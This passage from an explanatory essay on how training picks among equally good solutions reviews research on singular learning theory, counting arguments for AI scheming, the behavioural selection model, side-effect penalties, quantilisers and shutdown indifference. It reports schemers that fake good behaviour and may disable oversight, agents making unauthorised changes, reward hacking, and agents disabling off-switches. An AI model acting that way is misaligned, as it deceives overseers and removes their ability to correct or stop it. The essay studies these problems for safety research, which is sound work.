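One hypothesis, which extends the camera result, is that training tends to select solutions with a small norm. Emergent misalignment is consistent with this, since its general form needed a smaller change to the parameters than its narrow form. But some theorists argue that no simple penalty, on the norm or anything else, can reproduce the bias of gradient descent in deep networks.

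Another hypothesis is that training favours flat solutions, whose parameters can change a lot before the loss rises. Flat solutions often do better on new data, though researchers still dispute whether flatness is the cause. Like the norm, flatness changes when we rescale a hidden unit. For example, 1 × max(0, 2x − 2) and 2 × max(0, x − 1) are the same function, but adding 0.1 to the outer weight changes the output twice as much in the first version, so it is sharper in that direction.

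The volume hypothesis concerns how much of the parameter space each kind of solution occupies. The four rules for crossing a road illustrate it. Suppose the robot adds a if the light is green and b if no vehicle is moving, and crosses if the total exceeds a threshold. We draw a and b at random between 0 and 1, draw the threshold at random too, and keep only the draws that fit the training examples. The share of draws that produce each rule depends on the range of the threshold:

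| Rule: cross if | Each rule equally likely | Threshold from 0 to 1 | Threshold from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the light is green | 25% | 20% | 17% |
| no vehicle is moving | 25% | 20% | 17% |
| both are true | 25% | 20% | 33% |
| either is true | 25% | 40% | 33% |

If training were equally likely to pick any of the parameter settings that fit, these shares would predict its result. Two earlier tests of this idea disagreed. Peleg and Hein (2024) drew random networks until one fitted the training data, and found that it did worse on new data than a network trained by gradient descent. Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated volumes using a method from physics, and found that typical solutions often did as well as those from gradient descent, or better.

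Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that the first test used at most 32 training examples and the second far more. They studied image classifiers whose weights could only be 1 or −1. A random walk that avoided the accuracy levels it had already visited often let them estimate how many settings reached each level. For one of their networks on handwritten digits, accuracy on new images was:

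| Training images | Typical setting that fits them all | Gradient descent | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

With little data, gradient descent finds far better solutions than typical ones, so volume is a poor guide to which solution it will select. The gap narrows with more data, although for a deeper network it widened from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 images. These networks had at most about 152,000 weights, and Pakman and colleagues don't claim they represent modern large-scale training.

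*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates the volume of the region around a trained network in which networks behave similarly. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated chance of drawing a network from this region at random is one in 10 to the power of 360 million. Scherlis and Belrose also trained one image classifier normally and "poisoned" another by rewarding it for errors on a separate set of images. The poisoned classifier still fitted its ordinary training data, but by the end of training it occupied a smaller volume than the normal one. This fits the hypothesis, but Scherlis and Belrose don't know how accurate their estimates are. They consider the strongest version, in which training samples settings exactly in proportion to their Bayesian probability, "likely false".

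In at least one model, algorithms tend not to find the most common kind of solution. The model is the binary perceptron, a single artificial neuron whose weights can only be 1 or −1. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) explains that isolated solutions, which have no others nearby, are exponentially more numerous but hard to reach, and that algorithms tend to find rare solutions surrounded by many others.

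A fourth hypothesis is that training tends to select simple functions. Pakman and colleagues treat large volume as a consequence of this. They cite work showing that the chance of a random network computing a given function falls roughly exponentially as the function becomes more complex. The hypothesis can predict the outcome in a new case only if there is a measure of complexity before training begins.

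### Singular learning theory

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed a theory that gives volume an exact role, though in Bayesian inference rather than gradient descent. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for every setting of the parameters and raises the probability of those that predict the data well, instead of settling on one.

Watanabe's singular learning theory measures the room around a solution with a number λ, the local learning coefficient. The nearby parameter settings whose loss is within a small amount ε of the solution's fill some volume, and halving ε divides that volume by 2^λ. For the loss w₁² + w₂², these settings form a disc whose area halves when ε does, so λ is 1. For the two cameras, they form a strip along the line w₁ + w₂ = 2. Halving ε divides the strip's width by only √2, so λ is ½. A solution with a low coefficient is degenerate, meaning that many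 changes to its parameters barely affect the loss.

After n training examples, the probability of the region around a solution is roughly proportional to e^(−F), where F is called the free energy:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here L is the solution's average loss per example. If two solutions have equal loss, only the second term differs. With 1,000 examples and coefficients of 3 and 4, the more degenerate solution (the one with the coefficient of 3) is about 1,000 times as probable as the other, ignoring smaller terms.

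*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that this formula matters for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what people want. Most alignment methods work by changing the training data. Suppose the intended behaviour has a loss 0.01 lower per example than a simpler, unintended behaviour, but its more complicated rules make its coefficient 5 higher. The unintended behaviour then has an advantage of 5 log n from its simplicity and a disadvantage of 0.01n from its errors. At 1,000 examples, these are about 35 and 10, so the learner favours the unintended behaviour. At 10,000, they are about 46 and 100, so it favours the intended one. The preference switches at about 4,200 examples. Even if the intended behaviour is a specification's only optimum, training on too few examples could therefore produce a different behaviour.

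They expect human values to be complicated in this way, with many exceptions and fine distinctions that a shortcut could ignore. But the simpler solution isn't always worse. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment by Carroll and colleagues (2025) on small networks that had to infer a linear rule from examples. During training, the networks first approached a general method, which had a lower estimated coefficient, and later moved to a more complex solution based on memorising.

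The formula describes gradient descent only if the two kinds of learning favour the same solutions, and in the camera problem they need not. Every point on the line has the same loss and the same coefficient, so the formula can't distinguish (1, 1) from (2, 0), but which one gradient descent reaches depends on where it starts. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) states that there is little reason in advance to expect methods like gradient descent to favour degenerate solutions, and studies conditions under which a noisy version of it might. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, conclude that the later stages of gradient descent resemble a modified form of Bayesian inference that accounts for which regions the search can reach.

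Several studies have compared the coefficient with what networks learn. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, reports that it can reveal differences in complexity between models with similar training losses. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies it to grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but starts to do well on new data only much later. The study treats grokking as a competition between two solutions and finds that the estimated coefficient tracks the start of the improvement. This supports the explanation but doesn't yet show that the coefficient can predict the improvement in advance.

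Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, used the theory to choose an intervention. They trained small networks to classify strings of brackets. The networks could learn either of two rules. One checks that the brackets are properly nested, and the other checks only that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. The string ")(" passes only the second rule, but both rules classified the training data perfectly. Wang and Murfet estimated how each training example affected each rule's coefficient, then reweighted the examples to raise the coefficient of the rule they didn't want. Retraining with the new weights changed the proportion of networks that learned each rule in the direction they had predicted.

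This is good evidence that the theory can be useful for understanding gradient descent, although Wang and Murfet still describe the link between the two as a hypothesis. They also knew both rules beforehand, whereas a developer training a large language model usually has no list of the solutions that fit.

### Counting the goals that fit

Some researchers have tried to predict which kind of solution training will select in future AI systems by asking which kinds are most numerous. Their main concern is scheming, in which a model behaves well during training to gain power later. Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave the idea its modern form in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), and Joe Carlsmith set out what he calls the counting argument in *Scheming AIs* (2023).

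A model that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to get a high reward, but a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because nearly all such goals give it a reason to perform well in training so it can gain influence afterwards. There are therefore more schemers than non-schemers among the models that get a high reward, and other things being equal, training should produce a schemer. Carlsmith prefers a looser version of this argument, which says only that scheming deserves serious weight because a model could end up doing it in many ways. He estimated the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent for a somewhat better-than-human model that has coherent goals and understands its situation, if developers train it by ordinary methods on long, varied tasks.

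Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn arithmetic. They describe a network trained to add pairs of four-digit numbers on 992 examples. The number of ways to assign answers to all 100 million pairs has about 430 million digits. Even among the assignments that get the 992 examples right, almost none would get half of the remaining problems right, yet the network learned to add. Researchers have used poisoning to produce networks that fit the training data and fail everywhere else, but ordinary training doesn't produce them.

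Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour one. The probabilities depend on how we divide up the possibilities. If we list only two, "the model schemes" and "it doesn't", each gets 50 per cent. In the table of crossing rules, "either is true" has a probability of 25, 40 or 33 per cent, depending on whether we count rules or parameter settings and on the range of the threshold. We can turn a count into a probability only if we also have a measure, which assigns a weight to each thing we count.

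They also doubt that a model stores its goal separately from the rest of its behaviour, in a slot that training could fill with any of a vast number of goals. They think a goal is a summary of how the model behaves, and that people should predict behaviour first. They put the probability of scheming arising by itself at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

Several people who replied to the essay conceded that a uniform count fails and proposed a better measure. In the comments below the essay, Hubinger and John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, defended corrected versions of the argument. Counting parameter settings instead of functions gives simple functions more weight and removes the prediction that networks can't generalise. Defenders claimed that most of the weight still falls on goals that people don't want. One commenter added that a program that picks a goal at random may be simpler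 than one that specifies helpfulness.

A critic in the same discussion asks what counting the possible solutions adds once they are weighted by simplicity. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost all guesses about its bias are wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. Similarly, a vast number of strange rules would have fitted the levels in which researchers moved the coin, but moving it in 2 per cent of levels was enough to teach the CoinRun agents to find it.

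In CoinRun, moving the coin lowered the reward of agents that just ran right, but a sufficiently capable schemer would also go for the coin. As long as the model could recognise that it was in training, every goal that led to scheming would earn the same reward as the intended one, whatever examples the developer added. For the same reason, good results on held-out tests don't distinguish a schemer from an honest model. They show that training strongly favours some solutions, but not which goals it favours among those that produce the same answers.

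Other arguments are about which solutions training favours. Belrose and Pope expect networks to favour functions that change little when their inputs change a little, which would make training less likely to produce a model that suddenly turns on its developers after a subtle cue. A defender of the counting argument accepts that deception takes extra computation, since the model has to keep track of both the truth and its story, but thinks this might have very little effect. Neither side has measured how likely training is to produce a scheming model. The May 2026 post *counting arguments in ai safety* still makes the general argument only on the condition that there is no strong reason to expect the rarer outcome, and most of the disagreement is about whether such a reason exists.

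### Selection by behaviour

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model, which uses cause and effect, rather than a count of goals, to predict what training will select. A model's behaviour comes from what they call cognitive patterns, such as a habit or the pursuit of a goal, and training strengthens patterns that lead to rewarded actions. To predict which patterns will control a model after training, we ask which ones would lead to actions that cause training to keep them.

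A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes three kinds of pattern that do well by this test:

| Pattern | Aim in training | Likely behaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | Reward, or influence after training, for its own sake | Looks for new ways to get the same thing |
| Schemer | Influence after training, as a means to a long-term goal | May disable oversight or take power |
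| Kludge | A collection of habits that earned reward, such as storing test answers | Repeats the habits, but is unlikely to pursue very new strategies |

All three would store the answers to the leap-year tests if that earned more reward than an honest program. We can therefore use the model to predict cheating in training, but not to determine which of the three caused it. Selection acts on behaviour, so it can't rank patterns that behave identically. Ranking them requires a further assumption, such as a preference for simplicity, which brings back the problem of finding a measure.

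The claim that all three behave alike has a footnote, "Assuming a unique optimum". If two actions earn equal reward, a schemer and a kludge might choose differently and both survive training. Ties could then give developers some evidence about a model's motives, unless a schemer deliberately chose as an honest model would.

The follow-up also accepts a criticism from Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, that the behavioural selection model leaves out the effects of an AI reflecting on its own aims. It concedes that this reflection "might be the dominant cause of AI motivations". Aims could also change after training as AI systems gain memory and exchange messages with each other, so a correct account of selection might describe only the aims an AI starts with.

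### Forecasts and explanations

For the cameras, anyone can calculate the final weights before training starts. For the bracket networks, Wang and Murfet could predict which way a change in the data would shift the odds. For large language models, most explanations came after researchers had seen the result. Soligo's team, for example, compared the sizes of the narrow and general solutions after training both.

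Li and colleagues came closer to forecasting emergent misalignment, because they measured each prompt's distance from the training data before fine-tuning. For a real test, researchers would also need to choose in advance which layer of the network to measure, and then try the method on a new dataset.

A developer can also make predictions without any theory, by training many copies with different random seeds and counting how many behave in each way. If 30 of 50 small bracket networks learn proper nesting, about 60 per cent of further copies should too. This requires a test that separates the solutions, such as the string ")(". No one has such a simple test for telling an honest model from a schemer that can recognise tests, and training the largest models 50 times would be far too expensive. Neither Carlsmith's estimate of 25 per cent nor Belrose and Pope's estimate of 0.1 per cent comes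 from counting the results of training runs. The estimates differ by a factor of 250, though they don't refer to exactly the same conditions.

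## How can a designer choose among optima instead of leaving it to the optimiser?

A designer who can't predict which of several tied solutions training will select can change the problem so that fewer of them tie. Tests of language-model agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks, show why this may be worthwhile. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and tickets. It checked whether each agent finished the task and whether it did anything the user hadn't authorised, such as writing to the wrong record. In 12.8 per cent of the runs that met the user's goal, the agent also made an unauthorised change. A score based only on task success would rate those runs the same as runs without unauthorised changes. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) calls such behaviour in coding agents "harmful success", and warns that users who see a finished task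 may not notice the damage.

### A second criterion

Suppose the delivery robot can cross a small lobby by two routes, each taking 10 seconds. On one it avoids a vase, and on the other it knocks the vase over. As before, the owner would accept a delay of up to 500 seconds to save the vase, but the reward counts only time. The designer adds a rule that the robot should take the fastest route and, if several are equally fast, one that breaks nothing. This is a lexicographic order, which works like a dictionary that compares second letters only if the first letters match. Here the times match, so the robot takes the route that avoids the vase.

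Now suppose the harmful route takes 9.99 seconds. It is now the single fastest route, so the second criterion never applies and the robot breaks the vase. Measured times rarely match exactly, so a strict lexicographic order is fragile in practice.

Adding a tolerance fixes this. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines the order with a tolerance as a series of filters. We start with all policies, keep those whose return on the first objective is within ε of the best, and then choose among them by the second objective. With a tolerance of 0.05 seconds, both routes pass the first filter and the robot takes the safe one. The owner loses at most 0.05 seconds. However, the robot would still take a harmful route that took 9.94 seconds, because the safe route would then be 0.06 seconds slower than the best and would fail the first filter.

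A tolerance can also let an irrelevant option change the result. Suppose the safe route takes 10 seconds and the harmful one takes 9.96, which is within the tolerance, so the robot takes the safe one. If someone then opens a third route that also breaks the vase but takes 9.94 seconds, the cut-off falls to 9.99. The safe route no longer qualifies, so the robot breaks the vase on either of the remaining routes.

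A weighted sum avoids this problem by putting both criteria into one number, such as

total cost = seconds taken + w × vases broken

With w at 500, the robot breaks the vase only if doing so saves more than 500 seconds, which is what the owner wants. The weighted sum also accounts for how serious each harm is. With a tolerance of 0.05 seconds, by contrast, the robot would accept a delay of 0.04 seconds to avoid scuffing a skirting board or injuring a guest, but would not accept a delay of 0.06 seconds to avoid either. The drawback of the weighted sum is that the designer has to give each kind of harm a value in seconds, which assumes that harm and time are comparable.

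The two methods can also give the same result. If the robot's clock counts whole seconds, a penalty of half a second for breaking the vase decides every tie and never outweighs a difference in time. For any finite list of options, some weight is small enough to do the same. A designer who thinks no saving of time could justify a harm may want to rank safety above time instead, but this order needs a tolerance too. Under a strict order, the robot would take an hour's detour to reduce the risk to the vase from one in a billion to zero.

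Strict lexicographic policies are fairly easy to compute. We find the greedy actions for the first objective in each state, then optimise the second objective using only those actions. Thresholds and tolerances are harder because the right action can depend on how much of the tolerance has already been used. A robot with 30 seconds to spare on a whole trip might choose a quieter street at a certain corner, but it should not do so at the same corner if it has already used up the 30 seconds. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, note that the Bellman equation doesn't apply to such tasks, and that earlier learning methods had no theoretical guarantees and sometimes failed to reach the goal. They propose a method that optimises the policy directly, but claim only that it has the potential to solve these problems.

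*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies thresholds while a language model is generating an answer, without further training. Its method maximises one main reward and requires each of the others to reach a minimum. The secondary rewards therefore take priority until they reach their minimums, after which they have no effect.

### Penalties for side effects

A rule about vases protects vases. Side-effect penalties are meant to cover harms that the designer didn't think to list. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measure the size of an action's effect by how much it changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. The designer supplies some auxiliary rewards, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the best return available under auxiliary reward i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ be the action of doing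 nothing. Then

penalty(s, a) = the sum over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

scale(s) = the sum over i of Qᵢ(s, ∅)

new reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

where λ sets how cautious the agent is. Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, worth 4, 4 and 2 if the robot does nothing, and the third requires an intact vase. Breaking the vase changes these values to 4, 4 and 0. The penalty is 2 and the scale is 10, so with λ at 0.67, the default in the experiments, the robot loses 0.134. That is enough to break a tie, but not to outweigh a gain of more than 0.134.

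If λ is too large, the agent won't do its job. In the experiments, reaching the goal earned 1 and ended the episode. All the auxiliary values then fell to zero, so the penalty equalled the scale and the new reward was 1 − λ. With λ above 1, this reward was negative, and the agents never reached the goal.

Turner and colleagues tested the method on five small grids, each with a different way to go wrong. An agent could push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable its own off-switch, rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back to break, or stop a pallet that was already moving. The table shows which agents got the best available result:

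| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Conveyor belt | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Full method | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compares with the starting state | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Compares with never having acted | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Penalises only losses of ability | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

None of the agents had a definition of a side effect, and as few as five random auxiliary rewards were enough. The last row shows why the formula counts gains as well as losses. An agent that disables its off-switch can pursue almost every goal better than one that has been switched off, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from disabling the switch.

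Even the full formula can miss a delayed effect. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step the agent stays on, and the agent has two steps in which to disable its off switch. If it does nothing now, it can still disable the switch at the next step. Comparing "disable now" with "do nothing now" therefore gives a penalty of only 1, whereas comparing it with shutdown would give 1/(1 − γ), or 250 with the paper's γ of 0.996. The agent that passed the test used a model of the environment to look several steps ahead, and a version that learned without a model failed.

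Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, begin with a reason for caring about side effects, which is that people may want the agent to do something else in the same place later. They give the agent an extra reward for keeping future tasks possible. If the environment is deterministic and every state is equally likely to be the next goal, this reward is

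β × D(s) × the average over goals i of γ^(Nᵢ(s))

Here Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps needed to reach goal i from state s, β is the weight on future tasks, and D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. Once the vase is broken, every goal that requires it becomes unreachable and contributes zero.

This reward also gives the agent an unwanted incentive to stop other people from using things up. In one test, a dish of sushi moved along a conveyor belt towards a diner. No future task would be able to involve the dish once the diner had eaten it, so the agent took it off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues solve this with a baseline, the state s′ that the world would have reached if the agent had done nothing. They replace Nᵢ(s) with the larger of Nᵢ(s) and Nᵢ(s′). A goal that would have become impossible anyway then contributes nothing to the reward, whatever the agent does. They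 prove that this removes the incentive to interfere in deterministic environments.

Their results, as the average number of mistakes per episode, were:

| Extra reward | Sushi taken | Vase broken | Box stuck | Side effects in a two-box puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
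| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 |

An agent that earns a reward for being able to return to the start has no reason to be careful when the task requires an irreversible step. If it has to move a box and can't move it back, for example, it loses the reward whichever way it moves the box, so it takes the shortest path. The exact version of the future-task method ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes. The neural network version could handle that puzzle, but still averaged 1.04 side effects, compared with 3 for an agent without the extra reward.

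Both methods depend on a baseline, and the two papers recommend different ones. Krakovna and colleagues compare the world with how it would be if the agent had never acted. Turner and colleagues point out that the vase on the conveyor belt would have broken under this baseline. An agent that has earned its reward for rescuing the vase is still penalised while the vase is intact, so it puts the vase back on the belt. Turner and colleagues prefer to compare each action with doing nothing from that moment on.

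Krakovna and colleagues reply with another vase example, in which an agent has to open a door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. Opening the door incurs a penalty for the expected breakage, whether or not the agent closes it afterwards. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so the agent has no incentive to close the door. If every change is penalised, the agent could even be penalised for closing it. Krakovna and colleagues leave the general choice of baseline open. It may not be obvious what "doing nothing" means for a given system. For a delivery robot halfway across a road, standing still isn't harmless.

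Turner and colleagues' method also works outside these small grids. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, reports that it avoided side effects in complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, with little extra computation and no loss of task performance. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt the penalty to language-model agents by replacing the auxiliary rewards with weaker models' scores. They find that this reduces harmful actions, but the designer still has to name a safe baseline action.

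### Settling for good enough

A designer can also have the system pursue the objective less hard, instead of adding to it. Satisficing means accepting any option that reaches a set threshold. With a limit of 12 seconds, both routes across the small lobby are acceptable, even if the harmful one takes 9.99. The robot no longer has to break the vase, but it still might, because the threshold makes more routes acceptable without determining which one the robot takes. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of work by its researcher Jessica Taylor, mentions another objection, which is that a satisficing system might build a maximiser to do its work, because maximising is a very effective way to reach a threshold.

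Taylor's alternative, the quantiliser, specifies how the system picks an action. It starts from a base distribution D, such as the probability that a person would take each action. It ranks the actions by the objective, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and samples from that part in proportion to D. If q is 1, it samples from all of D. As q approaches zero, it approaches a maximiser limited to actions that have nonzero probability under D.

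Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the property behind Taylor's safety guarantee. The probabilities in the top fraction add up to q, so the quantiliser divides each by q to make them add up to 1. An action that straddles the cut-off gets less than this and an action below it gets nothing. If Q(a) is the quantiliser's probability of action a, then for every action

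Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now let c(a) be the true cost of an action, which can't be negative and which the designer needn't know. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected cost under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under D

For example, suppose people break the vase on one crossing in 1,000, and each breakage is as bad as a 500-second delay. The expected loss is then 0.5 seconds per crossing. A quantiliser with q at 0.1 samples from the fastest tenth of human crossings, so its expected loss is at most 5 seconds. The loss reaches 5 seconds if every crossing that breaks the vase is among the fastest tenth, because one in 100 of those crossings then breaks it. If breakages are unrelated to speed, the expected loss stays at 0.5 seconds. A maximiser that finds a slightly faster route through the vase breaks it on every crossing, a loss of 500 seconds each time.

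Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same limit on harm does better on the objective. A KL penalty keeps a policy close to a reference model too, but it applies to the average departure from that model, while the quantiliser's limit applies to each action separately.

The filtered model in Dymetman's five-answer example is a quantiliser with q = 0.5. It doubles the probability of the program with the stored test answers, the largest increase the 1/q bound allows. A quantiliser does not remove a bad solution that is already common in the base distribution.

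The quantiliser doesn't settle exact ties either. Suppose the robot crosses the larger lobby from the earlier example, which has three tied 40-second routes, and the base distribution gives each a probability of one third. With q at one third, the quantiliser keeps only one route. Carey notes that it may order tied actions arbitrarily, so the route it keeps might be the one that breaks the vase. The bound still holds, because the probability of breaking the vase rises from one third to one, and the bound allows it to triple.

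The guarantee also weakens over a series of decisions. If the robot makes ten decisions and quantilises each with q at 0.1, a sequence of actions can be up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution. To keep that factor at 10 for the whole trip, q would have to be about 0.79 at each decision, which allows little improvement on human behaviour. Quantilising whole trips avoids this, but the designer then needs a trusted distribution over whole trips. According to MIRI's summary, Taylor found that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilising to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten one, then raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. Krakovna and colleagues object that a quantiliser will still sometimes take harmful actions.

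Carey adds that the guarantee depends on a limit to how much good the objective can overlook. Suppose half of all human crossings do hidden damage worth 1,000 seconds and the other half do hidden good worth 1,000. The average crossing is harmless, but the fastest tenth might all be damaging. Carey proves that without any limit on hidden good or hidden harm, only plain imitation of the base distribution has a guarantee.

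He compared the methods on three games with deliberately poor objectives, using hundreds or thousands of recorded human attempts as the base distribution. In one, a car had to cross a hill but was rewarded for being far to the right, and a reinforcement learning agent stayed on the right-hand hill instead of finishing. In all three games, the agents that maximised the objective exploited it, and the quantilisers did better by the true score. He claims in the abstract that quantilisation outperforms the baselines on these tasks, but according to the results section it did somewhat worse than plain imitation in two of the three. In the third, where a simulated one-legged robot had to hop forward, only a strict quantiliser with q at 0.01 clearly beat imitation.

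No published work appears to test Taylor's method on a language model, but best-of-N sampling, a common technique, has a similar guarantee. A model produces N answers and a scoring model picks the best. A harmful answer can be selected only if it is among the N, so its probability is at most N times its probability when the model produces a single answer. Choosing from ten samples therefore has the same bound as a quantiliser with q at 0.1.

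*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests a softer version on models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. It draws 75 candidates and chooses one at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be chosen. A parameter β controls how much the score affects the choice. Without any selection, the model completed 43.8 per cent of tasks safely.

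| Condition | Safe completion, highest score | Safe completion, softer choice | Violations, highest score | Violations, softer choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-responsive dynamics (β = 16) | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Over-responsive dynamics (β = 8) | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Output noise (β = 2) | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

Choosing less strictly improved both safety and performance here because the highest scores were unreliable. But the values of β differ eightfold between conditions, and choosing too loosely loses most of the benefit, so a designer would need to know roughly how the scores are wrong.

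*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is less favourable to such methods. It predicts that they would reduce performance too much, because they restrict all of an agent's planning and not just the harmful part. It is more positive about limiting how far ahead an agent optimises, citing Farquhar and colleagues (2025), who found that language-model agents avoided some multi-step reward hacking when training ignored distant outcomes and relied on approval of each step.

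### Treating the reward as evidence

The methods so far all take the written objective as given, and either add to it or have the system pursue it less hard. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) treats the written objective as evidence of what the designer wants. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they have in mind, and uses Bayesian inference to find which true rewards could have led them to write the one they did.

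Suppose the designer wrote the reward "−1 per second" for a lobby without vases. The designer would have written this whether or not they cared about vases, so the reward is no evidence either way. If the robot started out thinking that the designer was equally likely to care or not, it still does. If the designer's lobby did contain vases, leaving them out of the reward is evidence that the designer doesn't care about them. If a designer who cared would have forgotten them only one time in 100, the probability that vases matter falls from one half to about 1 per cent.

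The robot next has to decide what to do in a lobby with a vase. If it maximises expected value, it gives up 0.01 seconds to save the vase when the probability that a vase is worth 500 seconds exceeds one in 50,000, so even a 1 per cent probability is far more than enough. *Inverse Reward Design* goes further and uses risk-averse planning. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes several ways to do this, such as maximising the worst reward among a sample of plausible objectives, or comparing each state's reward with that of a baseline. Under the worst-case rule, the robot avoids the vase if even one objective in the sample assigns value to it.

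Krakovna and colleagues point out that this caution also makes an agent avoid beneficial new things. For example, the robot may refuse to use a newly installed lift because some plausible objective penalises it. The method can also fail to be cautious when it should be. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features specified in advance, so if vases aren't among those features, none of the plausible objectives includes them.

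*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a related approach to language models. It changes best-of-N sampling by subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer unlike the model's typical ones, because the scoring model is least reliable on such answers. The penalty also lowers the scores of unusual answers that are excellent.

When plausible objectives conflict, the agent can also ask someone. Asking is worthwhile only if the answer could change what the agent does, and the change would matter enough to justify asking. In the small lobby, asking about the vase could save at most 0.01 seconds. Suppose instead that someone blocks the safe route and the only other way round takes 400 seconds. If the vase is equally likely to be worth nothing or 500 seconds, the direct route averages 260 seconds, counting the possible loss of the vase. If the robot spends 20 seconds asking and then takes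 the better route, the average falls to 225 seconds.

Current agents are poor at recognising when to ask. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, agents made unauthorised changes in 38.8 per cent of runs on ambiguous tasks, compared with an average of 8.4 per cent for the other kinds of trap. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) tested several trained versions of its agents on tasks where it wasn't clear which contact the user meant, and none had learned to ask. It cites one study that attributes this failure to the way language models learn to predict text, which teaches them to fill in missing details. Another study it cites taught agents to ask by training them on examples of clarifying dialogue.

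### A tie made on purpose

An agent that earns reward by working has a reason to stop people from switching it off, so designers have tried to create a tie between staying on and being switched off. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a guard who keeps a finger on a detonator in case an AI turns hostile. The AI could still misbehave if it first took control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard, but it would have no reason to do so if it were indifferent to what the guard did.

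Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, analysed objectives meant to make an agent shut down safely when someone presses a button, without giving it a reason to prevent or cause the press. A LessWrong page, also called *Utility indifference*, gives a formula for the compensation such an agent needs. Let U be its normal objective and S its objective after the press. When someone presses the button, the agent receives S plus

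θ = the best expected value of U − the best expected value of S

Suppose the delivery robot expects 100 from carrying on and 3 from shutting down properly. Then θ is 97, and the robot expects 100 either way. According to the page, researchers now consider this version flawed because it subtracts one of the agent's own objectives. Subtracting an objective can reward an agent for doing worse on it.

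The compensation also has to be based on the right alternative. Suppose the robot can get a reward of 100 by taking a route that avoids the button, or 90 by going to the button and carrying on from there. If the designer gives it 90 for shutting down, it is indifferent between shutting down and carrying on once it reaches the button, but it still prefers the route that avoids the button. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) criticises this version and suggests giving the agent the reward it would expect if it avoided shutdown, which here is 100.

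Even a perfect tie doesn't guarantee that the robot does what the designer wants. Suppose a wire in the button has come loose and fixing it would lose the robot 0.01 in deliveries. The robot expects 100 whether or not the button works, so it leaves the wire loose. If it can use the button's parts for something worth 0.01, it takes the button apart. Indifference removes the large incentive to resist shutdown, but tiny losses and gains then determine what the robot does, just as a difference of 0.01 seconds determined what happened to the vase.

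*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that Soares and colleagues wanted agents to obey the shutdown button and also to tend to repair broken safety measures. An indifferent agent has no reason to make those repairs. *Human Control* (2023) proves that indifference can produce an agent that follows shutdown instructions, but only under strong assumptions, including that the person stays vigilant, that shutdown remains possible, and that caution has no downside for the agent. An indifferent agent also doesn't prepare for a shutdown instruction, so it may build other agents that won't obey one.

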